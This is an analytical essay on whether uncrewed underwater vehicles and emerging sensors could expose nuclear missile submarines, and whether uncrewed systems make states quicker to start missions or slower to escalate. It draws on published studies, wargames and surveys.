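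Instead of trailing a submarine, a navy might also try attaching a beacon to its hull, which it would have to do in or near the rival's port. A signal strong enough for the hunters to detect at a distance could also be detected by the submarine's owner. Underwater robots can also inspect hulls for such devices.

### Following the whole fleet

A disarming strike requires the hunters to know where every missile submarine is at the same moment. If they can follow each of five submarines 90% of the time and lose contact with each independently, they know where all five are only 59% of the time. To reach 95% for all five, they would need to follow each one 99% of the time.

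Every lost contact also creates uncertainty about which submarine is which. Analysts combine separate detections into tracks, each representing the path of a possible submarine. A new detection may fit several tracks or none. False alarms can line up by chance to form a convincing track of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick explains that once false alarms become too frequent, tracking software can fail no matter how much computing power it has.

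This difficulty protects large fleets much more than small ones. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so a rival that managed to follow it would be tracking Britain's entire second-strike force at sea.

Stefanick describes a race between the hunters and the defender's sensors, which favours the defender because the hunters have to search for so long. If the defender has a 1% chance each day of finding a particular vehicle, it has a 22% chance of finding it within 25 days and an 84% chance within 180. For an attack submarine, being found could mean losing the boat and its crew. A fleet of 100 UUVs would still have about 78 left after 25 days, so it could keep searching. Stefanick's argument is therefore weaker against many cheap vehicles than against a few attack submarines. However, a defender that finds one UUV can move its submarines elsewhere or send out more decoys.

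### Open oceans and bastions

| | American patrol areas | A Chinese or Russian bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of millions of km² | About 3 million km² |
| UUVs for a 95% chance of detecting one submarine in 10 days | About 7,500 over 30 million km² | About 750 |
| Main protection | Very quiet submarines and a vast area | Ships, aircraft, mines, seabed sensors and decoys |
| Main difficulty for a hunter | Covering enough water | Operating unnoticed for long enough |

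The sizes come from Stefanick, and the vehicle numbers are based on the illustrative figures above. American missile submarines patrol largely alone, because the long range of their missiles lets the submarines hide almost anywhere in the Atlantic or Pacific. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) gives this range as about 12,000 km. A rival would have to search an enormous area, and Stefanick considers these submarines "essentially invulnerable" at sea for at least the next 20 years.

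Chinese and Russian submarines are more exposed than American ones. Their bases are near American allies, which can watch them leave, and Stefanick thinks the submarines are easier to hear. Russia has been installing a seabed listening system called Harmony in the Arctic to help protect its submarines. China has large stocks of naval mines, including some that operators can control from shore.

The difference between the two fleets may be shrinking. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the US Navy could not be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He proposed following each one from the start of its patrol. That would tie up scarce attack submarines, which makes UUVs attractive even if they are worse at following submarines.

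### Would better sensors change the answer?

In the random-search formula, doubling the detection range halves the number of vehicles needed. The larger search would then need 3,750 vehicles instead of 7,500. A tenfold increase in range would cut the number to 750, which a major power might be able to buy. The feasibility of such a search therefore depends mainly on how much new technology improves detection.

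In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in International Security, Sanchez (2026) examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites, lasers and advanced acoustic sensors, and concludes that they will improve submarine detection only slightly. Of these, only AI that processes passive sonar signals offers a real gain, which Sanchez calls "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". The study finds it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

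An AI system can learn patterns in recorded sound that older software misses, and it can listen continuously. But the recording must still contain some trace of the submarine. Stefanick reports that published systems become less accurate when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and that nobody has thoroughly tested how well they work as conditions change from place to place. A defender can also collect far more recordings in its own waters than an intruder can.

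According to the abstract for a 2025 seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez's assessment of AI relies on unclassified research. Navies may have better systems, and AI is improving quickly, so the forecast is less certain for AI than for technologies with firmer physical limits.

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine because its steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum magnetometers can measure very small distortions, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only about 2.15 times the range. The manufacturer of a modern airborne detector claims a range of 1,200 metres. Coy calculates that the most sensitive quantum devices might reach about 10 km if nothing else disturbed the magnetic field.

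Magnetic noise limits the range at which a sensor can detect a submarine. Coy cites an experiment with an airborne sensor in which random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after processing. Putting that figure into Coy's formula gives a detection range of under 3 km. Even with a 10 km range, Coy says, continuous coverage of the oceans would need about a million floating detectors. According to Horowitz, Chinese researchers reported in April 2025 that they had tested a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone, but tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge network.

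Satellites can cover far more water but have trouble detecting what is below the surface. A laser can do this only if its light gets through the clouds and the water and back. Clouds cover between 50% and nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick estimates that a laser in low orbit would have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second, and that anything else about 10 metres across would create a false contact. Radar works through clouds and can sometimes detect the disturbance that a submarine makes on the surface. That disturbance is much harder to detect when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow and deep, as missile submarines normally are on patrol.

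### The case for transparent oceans

Other researchers think that this kind of analysis underestimates what many technologies could do together. A report published by the British think tank BASIC describes predictions from as early as the 1970s and 1980s that the sea would no longer hide submarines, but it still recommends that governments stop assuming missile submarines will always be invulnerable.

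Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues made the boldest forecast in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), judging it likely, and from some perspectives very likely, that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s. They imagined a dense network of satellites, aircraft, ships, UUVs and seabed sensors that could detect sound, magnetism, wakes, heat, chemicals and traces of radiation. Computers would compare the readings with a detailed model of the ocean and look for anything unusual. Bradbury and colleagues expected quieter submarines to reduce the probability only from "very likely" to "likely".

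The forecast came from a 2019 workshop. Its participants listed developments that might affect transparency, such as better batteries and underwater communication, and gave each a starting probability of 50%. They then judged how likely one development was to lead to another. For example, they put the probability of transparency at 90% if a state integrated the whole sensor network, and the probability of the oceans staying opaque at 75% if methods of avoiding detection succeeded. Software combined these judgements with opinions from scientific papers.

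This method makes the experts' assumptions clear but does not test them. The participants judged that sensors based on new science would be "very likely" to lead to effective ocean sensing, which is close to what their critics dispute. The report does not calculate how many vehicles the network would need or what it would cost. It defines a transparent ocean as one in which sensors may detect large objects such as submarines, which is a lower standard than following a whole fleet continuously.

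The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Stefanick is most confident about the next 20 years, while Bradbury and colleagues looked at the 2050s. Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, helps reconcile them by treating transparency as a matter of degree that changes over time. Mendenhall also points out that climate science and other civilian work increasingly drive improvements in ocean sensing. A country might therefore build part of such a network without setting out to hunt submarines.

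China is working on the most ambitious version. Horowitz describes a planned network with five layers:

- seabed observatories and microphones connected by cable
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- ocean-watching satellites
- AI software, called the "Deep Blue Brain", that combines everything

According to Asia Times, David Stupples thinks AI could combine such data into a coherent picture and predict where submarines will go. In the random-search formula, good predictions would reduce the area A, which helps as much as buying more vehicles. But the sensors must first get their data to the software, and Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because underwater communication is so difficult. The Chinese system is still in research and prototyping.

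Even if the seabed sensor network works, its location limits the danger to America's second strike. The sensors would be most useful in the South China Sea and the waters around Taiwan. American attack submarines operate there, but American missile submarines can reach their targets from far away. The network would therefore do more to protect Chinese missile submarines than to expose American ones.

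### Straits and harbours

Searching is much easier where submarines have to pass through a strait, because the sensors only have to cover a line rather than an area of open ocean. The Miyako Strait, one of the main routes from China's coastal seas to the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. If each UUV can detect a submarine up to 5 km away in either direction, 25 could cover the strait. The Chinese study estimated that a large seabed array would detect a slow submarine there at a range of 5 to 63 km, so between two and 25 arrays might be enough.

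A barrier of this kind would still produce false alarms, and the defender could jam it or cut its cables. It would also show only that a submarine had passed, so something else would have to follow the submarine. Chinese missile submarines can avoid the barrier by staying in their bastions, although they would lose the advantages of hiding in the Pacific.

The area just outside a naval base is the best place to start following a submarine. Satellites can photograph it at the pier, and its first few kilometres are predictable. Suppose ten of the illustrative UUVs wait outside a base on a straight coast. A submarine leaves at speed u in an unknown direction, and the vehicles begin searching T hours later. Their chance of ever detecting it is at most about

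P = 1 − exp(−2nWv/πu²T)

If the submarine travels at 9 km/h, the chance is 98% when the vehicles start after one hour and 15% when they start after a day. The real figures would be lower, because the formula assumes the vehicles can spread out as quickly as the search area grows. The calculation shows why Cold War navies tried to pick up submarines as they left port. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans could count Soviet missile submarines and "know exactly where they were", whether in port or at sea.

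States protect the routes their missile submarines take out of base. The US Navy escorts its missile submarines with armed vessels until they reach a place where they can dive safely. Stefanick expects uncrewed underwater vehicles to help the defender, because they can survey the same channels every day and notice new objects on the seabed, such as mines or hidden sensors.

Uncrewed vehicles can also attack submarines in harbour. On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service announced that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had hit and disabled a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. It released a video of an explosion beside the pier, but Russia's Black Sea Fleet denied that the attack had damaged any vessel. The video supports Ukraine's claim that it attacked the harbour, but the claim that it disabled the submarine relies much more on Ukraine's word.

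The target was a Kilo-class submarine, a diesel-electric type that can carry cruise missiles but has no role in Russia's submarine-based second strike. It was moored in a known place. The attack suggests that an underwater drone can get through a harbour's defences, which is worrying for a state that keeps most of its missile submarines in port. It provides no evidence that a drone can search for a submarine at sea, identify it or follow it.

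### Why fear can matter when detection fails

A government can measure its submarines' noise, but it cannot directly observe whether a rival has found them. A navy that had learned to follow a rival's submarines would keep this secret, since the rival would otherwise change its methods. An uneventful patrol is therefore only weak evidence that nobody was following. If a government discovers a UUV near its submarine base, technical studies showing that UUVs are bad at trailing submarines may not reassure it, and the dangerous reactions that Zhao and Baker describe become more likely.

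Governments also have to plan much further ahead than most of these studies cover. According to the Naval Submarine League, the new American Columbia-class missile submarines will remain in service until 2080. Stefanick's estimate of at least 20 safe years covers only part of that time. Baker asks whether navies can safely keep relying on submarines to stay ahead of detection when industry is moving so quickly. A government could reasonably accept that its submarines are safe today and still order more missiles in case the submarines become easier to find.

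Mistaken confidence is dangerous too. A false track looks the same as a real one on a commander's screen. If a network appears to track all five of a rival's missile submarines, but two of the tracks are false, its owner may believe that a disarming strike would succeed, even though the rival would still have two submarines to retaliate with.

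## Do states act differently when no crew is at risk?

An uncrewed vehicle that cannot follow a missile submarine can still cause a crisis if a rival finds it where it should not be. The chance of that depends on how many vehicles governments send, and the consequences depend partly on how governments react when they lose one. Baker and Lin-Greenberg both expect governments to send more missions when nobody is aboard, and Lin-Greenberg also expects them to react more mildly to losses. The two claims need separate evidence, because a government could send many drones and still bomb whoever shoots one down. Almost all the research concerns aircraft.

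### Starting more missions

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 American military officers whether they would advise attacking a rival's chemical weapons factory. Each officer read one version of the scenario, in which special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone would carry out the attack. In every version, the rival had a 50% chance of attacking the force and the mission had a moderate chance of success. With a drone, 63% of officers would have advised the attack, compared with 31% for the bomber and 8% for special forces. Each group had only about 26 officers, so the true gaps could be much narrower or wider.

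The public's answers were less clear. When 303 Americans answered the same question, the type of force made no significant difference. Lin-Greenberg then asked another 1,609 how much they approved of the plan, and this time varied its chance of success. If success was likely, 77% approved of using a drone, 61% a crewed aircraft and 53% ground forces. If success was unlikely, the figures fell to 40%, 20% and 16%, so even a drone attack had less support than a ground attack that was likely to succeed.

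*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reported a survey for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The survey's 259 Americans, 263 Indians and 656 people recruited as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the military, were all more willing as groups to send drones than crewed aircraft into disputed territory. The size of the gap is uncertain. The report gives almost 52% support for drones among the American public and about ten points less for crewed aircraft. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a news summary of the same survey, gives 70% and 38% without specifying the group.

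The effect looks much smaller in Europe. In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.00 for drones and 3.77 for paratroopers, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Most of the gap came from Poland. Telling people that drones put no soldiers at risk hardly changed the result, while reminding them that drone strikes often kill civilians cut support by more than a point.

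Some of the preference for drones may also come from what people infer from the choice of weapon. Someone who hears that a government is sending drones may assume that the area is too dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three experiments that tried to prevent this assumption by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for drones and for ground troops then did not differ, even though the drones still spared soldiers' lives.

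The public is unlikely to hear about a secret underwater mission, so the views of officers and leaders matter more here. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which American presidents and national security officials also favoured drones. In a planning exercise from the 2019 dissertation, seven teams with military experience had to arrange a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border. Six sent only a drone. The seventh also sent a crewed plane, partly because its members thought the rival would hesitate to shoot at people.

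However, every team had to send something, so the exercise only shows planners replacing a crewed flight with a drone. It doesn't test Baker's worry that governments will add missions they would otherwise have skipped. None of these studies counted real missions, so the best evidence about officers is still what 78 of them said they would do in a hypothetical scenario involving a factory.

### Reacting to a loss

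To test whether the loss of a crew affects retaliation, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 participants, who ranged from enlisted personnel to an army colonel. Each team of three to five people acted as a planning cell in an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country in a border dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The briefings were otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

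All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. One drone team moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and planned to give future drones a fighter escort. The other two either raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission, or sent aircraft on a show of force. Of the teams that had lost a crew, two wanted to weaken Katunia's air defences, and the third planned to attack any troops who got in the way of recovering the bodies. All three still tried to limit the damage, and one settled on hitting a single missile site after a long argument.

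The players' discussions may explain why the plans differed. A participant in a drone game joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while the colonel, whose team had lost a crew, said that "the gloves are off". The drone teams still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and one threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another drone.

Seven games is a tiny sample, and Lin-Greenberg (2019) says in *Game of Drones* that an ideal version would have hundreds. Still, if crews made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance of random assignment putting exactly those three in the crewed group, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A bigger limitation is that nobody played Katunia, so the games could not show whether a mild response would have encouraged it to shoot down another aircraft.

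A survey of 158 American officers produced a similar result. Some read about a lost drone and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even compared with cases in which the pilot survived. The dissertation gives percentages for 78 officers:

| What the rival's attack did | Officers who chose a show of force or an airstrike | Officers who chose an airstrike |
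|---|---|---|
| Destroyed a drone | 37% | 21% |
| Destroyed a crewed aircraft; pilot rescued | 53% | 32% |
| Destroyed a crewed aircraft; pilot captured | 68% | 26% |
| Destroyed a crewed aircraft; pilot killed | 81% | 57% |

A death clearly made officers more aggressive. The table is weaker evidence that a crew matters when everyone survives, because each group had only about 20 officers and the top two rows differ by just three people in one column and two in the other. Even when only a drone was lost, a fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site.

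In the CNAS survey, 23% of the American public would have shot down a rival's aircraft in retaliation for the loss of a drone, compared with 64% for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In India the gap was smaller and not statistically significant, and respondents were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a drone. The survey's report suggests that Indians may be more used to border clashes. The Indian result matters because India has a long-running territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

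*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) combines experiments like these with histories of American and Israeli drone operations. It concludes that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. Besides restraint after a loss, it gives two reasons: drones collect intelligence that can prevent a dangerous conflict, and a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. The publisher's summary says the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than often claimed, but the book, in a passage Dizikes quotes, more cautiously calls the trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

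### A wargame in which restraint ran out

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame set in a future East Asian conflict in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft.

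Nobody had died until Japan and the United States chose to sink a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China responded with a missile attack on the allied fleet that killed or injured more people. When the game ended, the American side was considering strikes on Chinese aircraft carriers.

This is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's results. Those games stopped after one loss, whereas RAND's continued through several, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke a stronger response. The foundation thinks China's attacks looked low-risk because they hit only machines. Apparently, repeated attacks that kill no one can still lead one side to decide to use lethal force.

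However, RAND had no comparison group. If the anti-submarine aircraft had carried crews, the allies might have hit back sooner. According to the foundation, RAND believes escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. A Predator with a pilot on the ground belongs in the safer group. An out-of-contact UUV is harder to classify because it has no crew to lose, but its software must make some decisions.

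RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems caused unintended escalation. Speed is less of a concern for a UUV travelling at 10 km/h than for a missile defence system. RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones applies more directly. A navy that replaces a submarine patrol with UUVs might lower the risk of a deadly incident but also give its rival less reason to hold back.

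### Turkey, Iran and the South China Sea

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone, apparently Russian, that had strayed across its border. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. According to Lin-Greenberg, Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, announced sanctions and moved to stop Russian tourists from visiting Turkey.

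The two incidents make an unusually good comparison because they involved the same countries and came weeks apart. But the pilot was not the only difference. Russia could deny owning the drone, but hardly the jet. The jet was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in six weeks, so Russia may have been reacting to a pattern. And even with a pilot dead, Russia did not attack Turkey itself, which is a member of NATO.

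Iran shot down an American navy drone worth $130 million in June 2019. Donald Trump said that there was "nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States retaliated with a cyberattack. By Trump's account, American forces had been ten minutes from striking three Iranian sites when he called off the attack after hearing that it might kill 150 people. None of the drone teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames went that far.

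In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American UUV, an underwater glider, from the water off the Philippines while the American survey ship that operated it was nearby. The seizure caused the legal dispute described earlier. China returned the glider within days, and neither side used force.

In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the same sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days while the governments argued about an apology. The loss of the glider caused a much smaller dispute, which supports Lin-Greenberg's argument. But the glider was a cheap instrument for measuring the ocean, and its owner claimed it immediately, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if China found a UUV full of submarine recordings.

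Governments have also reacted more mildly to the loss of crews than the wargame teams did. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones, some crewed and some not. According to Lin-Greenberg, the United States usually responded to the loss of a crewed aircraft with no more than a strongly worded protest. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States assembled a large force nearby but never used it. If governments seldom retaliate with force even when a crew is lost, using uncrewed systems prevents less retaliation than the wargames suggest.

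### More missions, milder incidents

In a talk in February 2026, which Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, summarises, Lin-Greenberg set the increase in missions against the restraint after each loss. The total risk depends on the sizes of both effects:

escalations per year = missions × chance of an incident × chance that an incident escalates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a navy sends 2 crewed missions a year into a rival's waters. Each has a 0.3 chance of causing an incident, and each incident has a 0.10 chance of escalating. This gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.06 escalations a year, or about one every 17 years. The navy then switches to 40 uncrewed missions a year. The vehicles are small and quiet, so the chance of an incident falls to 0.1, and nobody dies, so the chance of escalation falls to 0.02. This gives 40 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.08 escalations a year, or one every 12 or 13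 years. Each uncrewed mission is 15 times less likely to lead to escalation than a crewed one, but the total risk has risen by a third. With these numbers, the total risk rises if the navy sends more than 30 uncrewed missions a year.

That point moves a long way if the assumptions change:

| Assumption about uncrewed missions | Break-even number of missions | Escalations per year with 40 missions |
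|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 0.08 |
| Incidents are as likely as with a crew (0.3) | 10 | 0.24 |
| Restraint is as strong as in the CNAS survey (0.036) | About 17 | 0.14 |
| Owners and rivals show no extra restraint (0.10) | 6 | 0.40 |
| The crewed missions continue as well | None | 0.14 |

Incidents may be more likely than the example assumes, because rivals are more willing to attack an uncrewed vehicle. In the CNAS survey, 72% of respondents from the American public would have shot down an intruding drone, but only 45% would have shot down a crewed aircraft. Governments behave similarly. Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone in 2017 after leaving crewed Iranian aircraft alone. Dizikes notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones, but that when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, they intercepted them without shooting them down. A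 UUV may be harder to find than a submarine, but a rival that finds one has less reason not to attack it.

The example also assumes a lot of restraint, with an uncrewed incident one-fifth as likely to escalate as a crewed one. Among the American public, support for retaliation fell from 64% for crewed incidents to 23% for uncrewed ones, or only to about a third of its level. Support for retaliation isn't the same as the chance of escalation, and the wargames showed a sharper contrast. Still, using the survey ratio would cut the break-even point almost in half.

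The bottom row may matter most, because the break-even calculation works only if uncrewed missions replace crewed ones. A navy that buys UUVs because it has too few attack submarines will probably keep those submarines in heavy use. In that case, every uncrewed mission adds some risk, even if its incidents are mild.

The formula, however, counts every escalation equally. If an escalation that begins with a lost machine does half as much harm on average as a crewed one, the original 40 missions carry the same expected harm as 0.04 crewed escalations a year, and the switch makes both the navy's sailors and its rival safer.

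### From the air to the sea

The evidence about starting missions probably applies underwater. Planners preferred drones to avoid losing people, and a submarine carries over a hundred, while the MC-12 carried four. The evidence about restraint applies best to ordinary losses, such as the glider, and least to a UUV that a rival finds near its own missile submarines.

The wargames tested how the owner reacts to losing a vehicle. But near a submarine base, the more dangerous reaction may come from the state that finds the vehicle, which has lost nobody and fears for its second-strike forces whether or not the intruder has a crew. For such incidents, it may be right to assume that the lack of a crew brings no extra restraint, which would put the break-even point at 6 missions a year.

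Lin-Greenberg tested how officers and members of the public would respond to an armed aircraft entering friendly airspace. Both groups were more willing to act aggressively against a drone than against a crewed aircraft, because they thought attacking a drone was less likely to lead to a wider conflict. This could make a coastguard quicker to use a depth charge on a UUV. The scenario did not involve a threat to anyone's nuclear forces, so the results do not show what the coastguard's government would do next.

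A large UUV is also less disposable than a Predator. A participant in Lin-Greenberg's wargames called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and the teams generally thought its wreckage was not worth fighting over. But one officer said that if the United States lost an extremely sensitive aircraft, it could send special forces or bomb the wreck. A captured Ghost Shark would expose software and stored data as well as hardware. According to CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, the absence of casualties reduces the pressure to retaliate, but sensitive technology may justify an operation to recover or destroy a vehicle. Such an operation would put people at risk.

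The wargame teams also learned at once what they had lost, where, and who had shot it down. The owner of a hidden UUV may know only that it has missed a scheduled message. A rival may have sunk it, or its battery may have failed. This uncertainty probably favours restraint at first, since a government can hardly retaliate for a loss it can't explain. But the owner may also have no response ready when the rival shows that it has the vehicle.

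Autonomy could change reactions too. A Predator has a pilot on the ground who answers for what it does. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths when the drone had more autonomy. If leaders expect to escape blame in the same way, they may send autonomous vehicles more freely. A foreign government might be less forgiving and may suspect that blaming the software is an excuse. Lin-Greenberg, quoted by Dizikes, treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

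Most of the people in these studies were American. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which describes a cross-national experiment, points out that earlier experiments on such weapons also relied heavily on American respondents, and that many used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated support. Terrorists have no missile submarines and cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. None of the wargames or officer surveys described here included Chinese or Russian officers, who are the ones who would have to interpret a UUV in a bastion.

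## Does concealment encourage riskier behaviour?

Lin-Greenberg's wargames tested the effect of removing the crew, but not of hiding the vehicle. If governments send uncrewed underwater vehicles on missions they would once have refused, the reason could be either that no crew is at risk or that the vehicles are hard to detect.

Real missions help to separate the effects of concealment from those of having no crew aboard. During the Cold War, submarines carrying a hundred or more people secretly spied on rival bases. Between 2024 and 2026, people across Europe reported uncrewed aircraft over airports and military sites, and governments struggled to establish who had sent them.

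### When a mission is worth the risk

A government that weighs costs against benefits sends a vehicle if

b > d(L + aR)

where b is the benefit of the mission, d is the chance that the rival detects the vehicle, and L is the loss if it does. The chance that the rival then establishes who sent the vehicle is a, and R is the cost of its response. Suppose b is 10, L is 5 and R is 20, in arbitrary units.

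| Chance of detection (d) | Chance of attribution (a) | Expected cost | Does the vehicle go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12.5 | No |

A rival that buys enough sensors to raise the chance of detection fivefold still does not stop the mission. If the rival could never identify the sender, the sender would lose only 5 even if detection were certain, so it would always send the vehicle. Attribution alone also has little effect. With a 0.1 chance of detection, certain attribution raises the sender's expected loss only to 2.5.

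Concealment lowers d and often a. A crew mainly raises L, though captured sailors also remove any doubt about who sent them. Suppose L is 100 and a is 1 for a crewed submarine, while L is 5 and a is 0.5 for a UUV. The benefit is still 10 and the harm from the response is still 20.

| | Well hidden (d = 0.05) | Easily seen (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed submarine | Expected cost 6, so it goes | Expected cost 60, so it stays home |
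| UUV | Expected cost 0.75, so it goes | Expected cost 7.5, so it goes |

With these numbers, either hiding the vessel or removing the crew is enough to make the mission worthwhile. Doing both makes less valuable missions worthwhile too, because a hidden UUV is worth sending for almost any benefit, while a hidden submarine requires a benefit above 6.

Concealment should therefore lead to more missions, but not necessarily to more incidents. Suppose a navy has 200 possible UUV missions, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 20. If its rival detects half of all vehicles, 125 missions are worth sending and the rival finds about 60 of them. If the rival detects only a tenth, 185 are worth sending, but the rival finds fewer than 20 of them.

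The worst result occurs when a navy underestimates how often its rival detects its vehicles. If it thinks the rival detects a tenth of them when the true figure is half, it sends 185 and the rival discovers more than 90. The navy would learn of its mistake quickly if the rival complained about each detection, but the rival may prefer to say nothing.

### Hiding weapons from a rival

The rule describes only the sender's behaviour. A rival that knows it may have failed to detect something can also become more dangerous, and some theories of war start from this problem.

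In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) modelled two states that choose how much to arm and then bargain in a crisis. In the model, neither state starts with any secrets, but each has a reason to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If a state may have either 10 armed UUVs or 50, its rival must either offer terms that would satisfy a state with 50 or offer less and risk a fight. A state with only 10 benefits from that uncertainty. The theory helps to explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

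*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a related model, in which a state considers developing weapons that would quickly shift the balance of power. If its rival can observe the weapons programme perfectly, the state doesn't start one, because it expects to be attacked before it finishes, and peace prevails. If the programme might stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it and present the rival with the finished weapons. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

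Suppose the rival would lose 30 units from a preventive war and 100 from facing the finished weapons. It would then prefer war whenever it put the chance of a secret programme above 30%. Seven in ten attacks made right at that threshold would hit a state that was building nothing.

This model suits a secret nuclear weapons programme better than UUVs. A fleet able to search an ocean for missile submarines would need thousands of vehicles, with factories and support ships that satellites can photograph. A country with only one missile submarine at sea has more to fear, because a few dozen vehicles near its base might be enough to find the submarine, and they could fit in shipping containers. Australia refuses to say how many Ghost Sharks it is buying, and such a country would find the same refusal more worrying from a hostile neighbour.

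Uncertainty can also make war less likely, though. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from their own and their rivals' current and past capabilities. The model still produces some wars, but fewer than models in which states know exactly how power will shift. A government has less reason to fight over UUVs today if it is unsure whether they will ever threaten its submarines.

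### Hiding an incident from the public

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The United States found out but kept the secret for about half a century, according to a Lawfare review of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018). Carson, a political scientist, argues that rivals sometimes cooperate in this way to keep a limited conflict from escalating.

The two governments usually know who is involved. According to War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?*, Carson thinks most attempts at concealment fail and that the secrecy mainly affects the public. If American voters had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, they might have demanded a wider war. A state that intervenes covertly can also signal to its rival that it wants to keep the fighting limited, and a rival that discovers the intervention but doesn't publicise it can signal the same. Hudson Institute's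 review notes that Carson doesn't consider this a "master cause" of all wartime secrecy.

Carson's theory is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's because the secrets are kept from different people. Hidden arming is dangerous when the rival government doesn't know about it, whereas the secrecy Carson describes helps when the rival government does know and can avoid a public quarrel. A UUV could fit either theory. If Chinese officials find an American vehicle and Washington privately admits owning it, both sides can drop the matter. If Washington denies everything, Beijing gets no signal of restraint and still has to guess how many others there are.

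A private settlement also requires that nobody else knows about the incident. Fishermen who haul up a strange vehicle may post photographs before either government has decided what to say. Carson's examples come largely from wars in which governments controlled much more of the evidence.

### When states reveal what they can do

A state that can find its rival's hidden vehicles has to decide whether to say so. Revealing the ability would discourage some of the rival's missions, but it would also tell the rival what to fix. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long argue that states are more willing to reveal a secret ability if they could replace it and doubt that the rival can counter it.

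In the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet navy would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans took years to regain some of the tracking ability they had lost. Before the secret got out, Soviet leaders sent submarines to sea with too much confidence in their concealment, like the mistaken navy in the example above.

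After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. Green and Long think it could risk losing this source because it had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow to change their communications.

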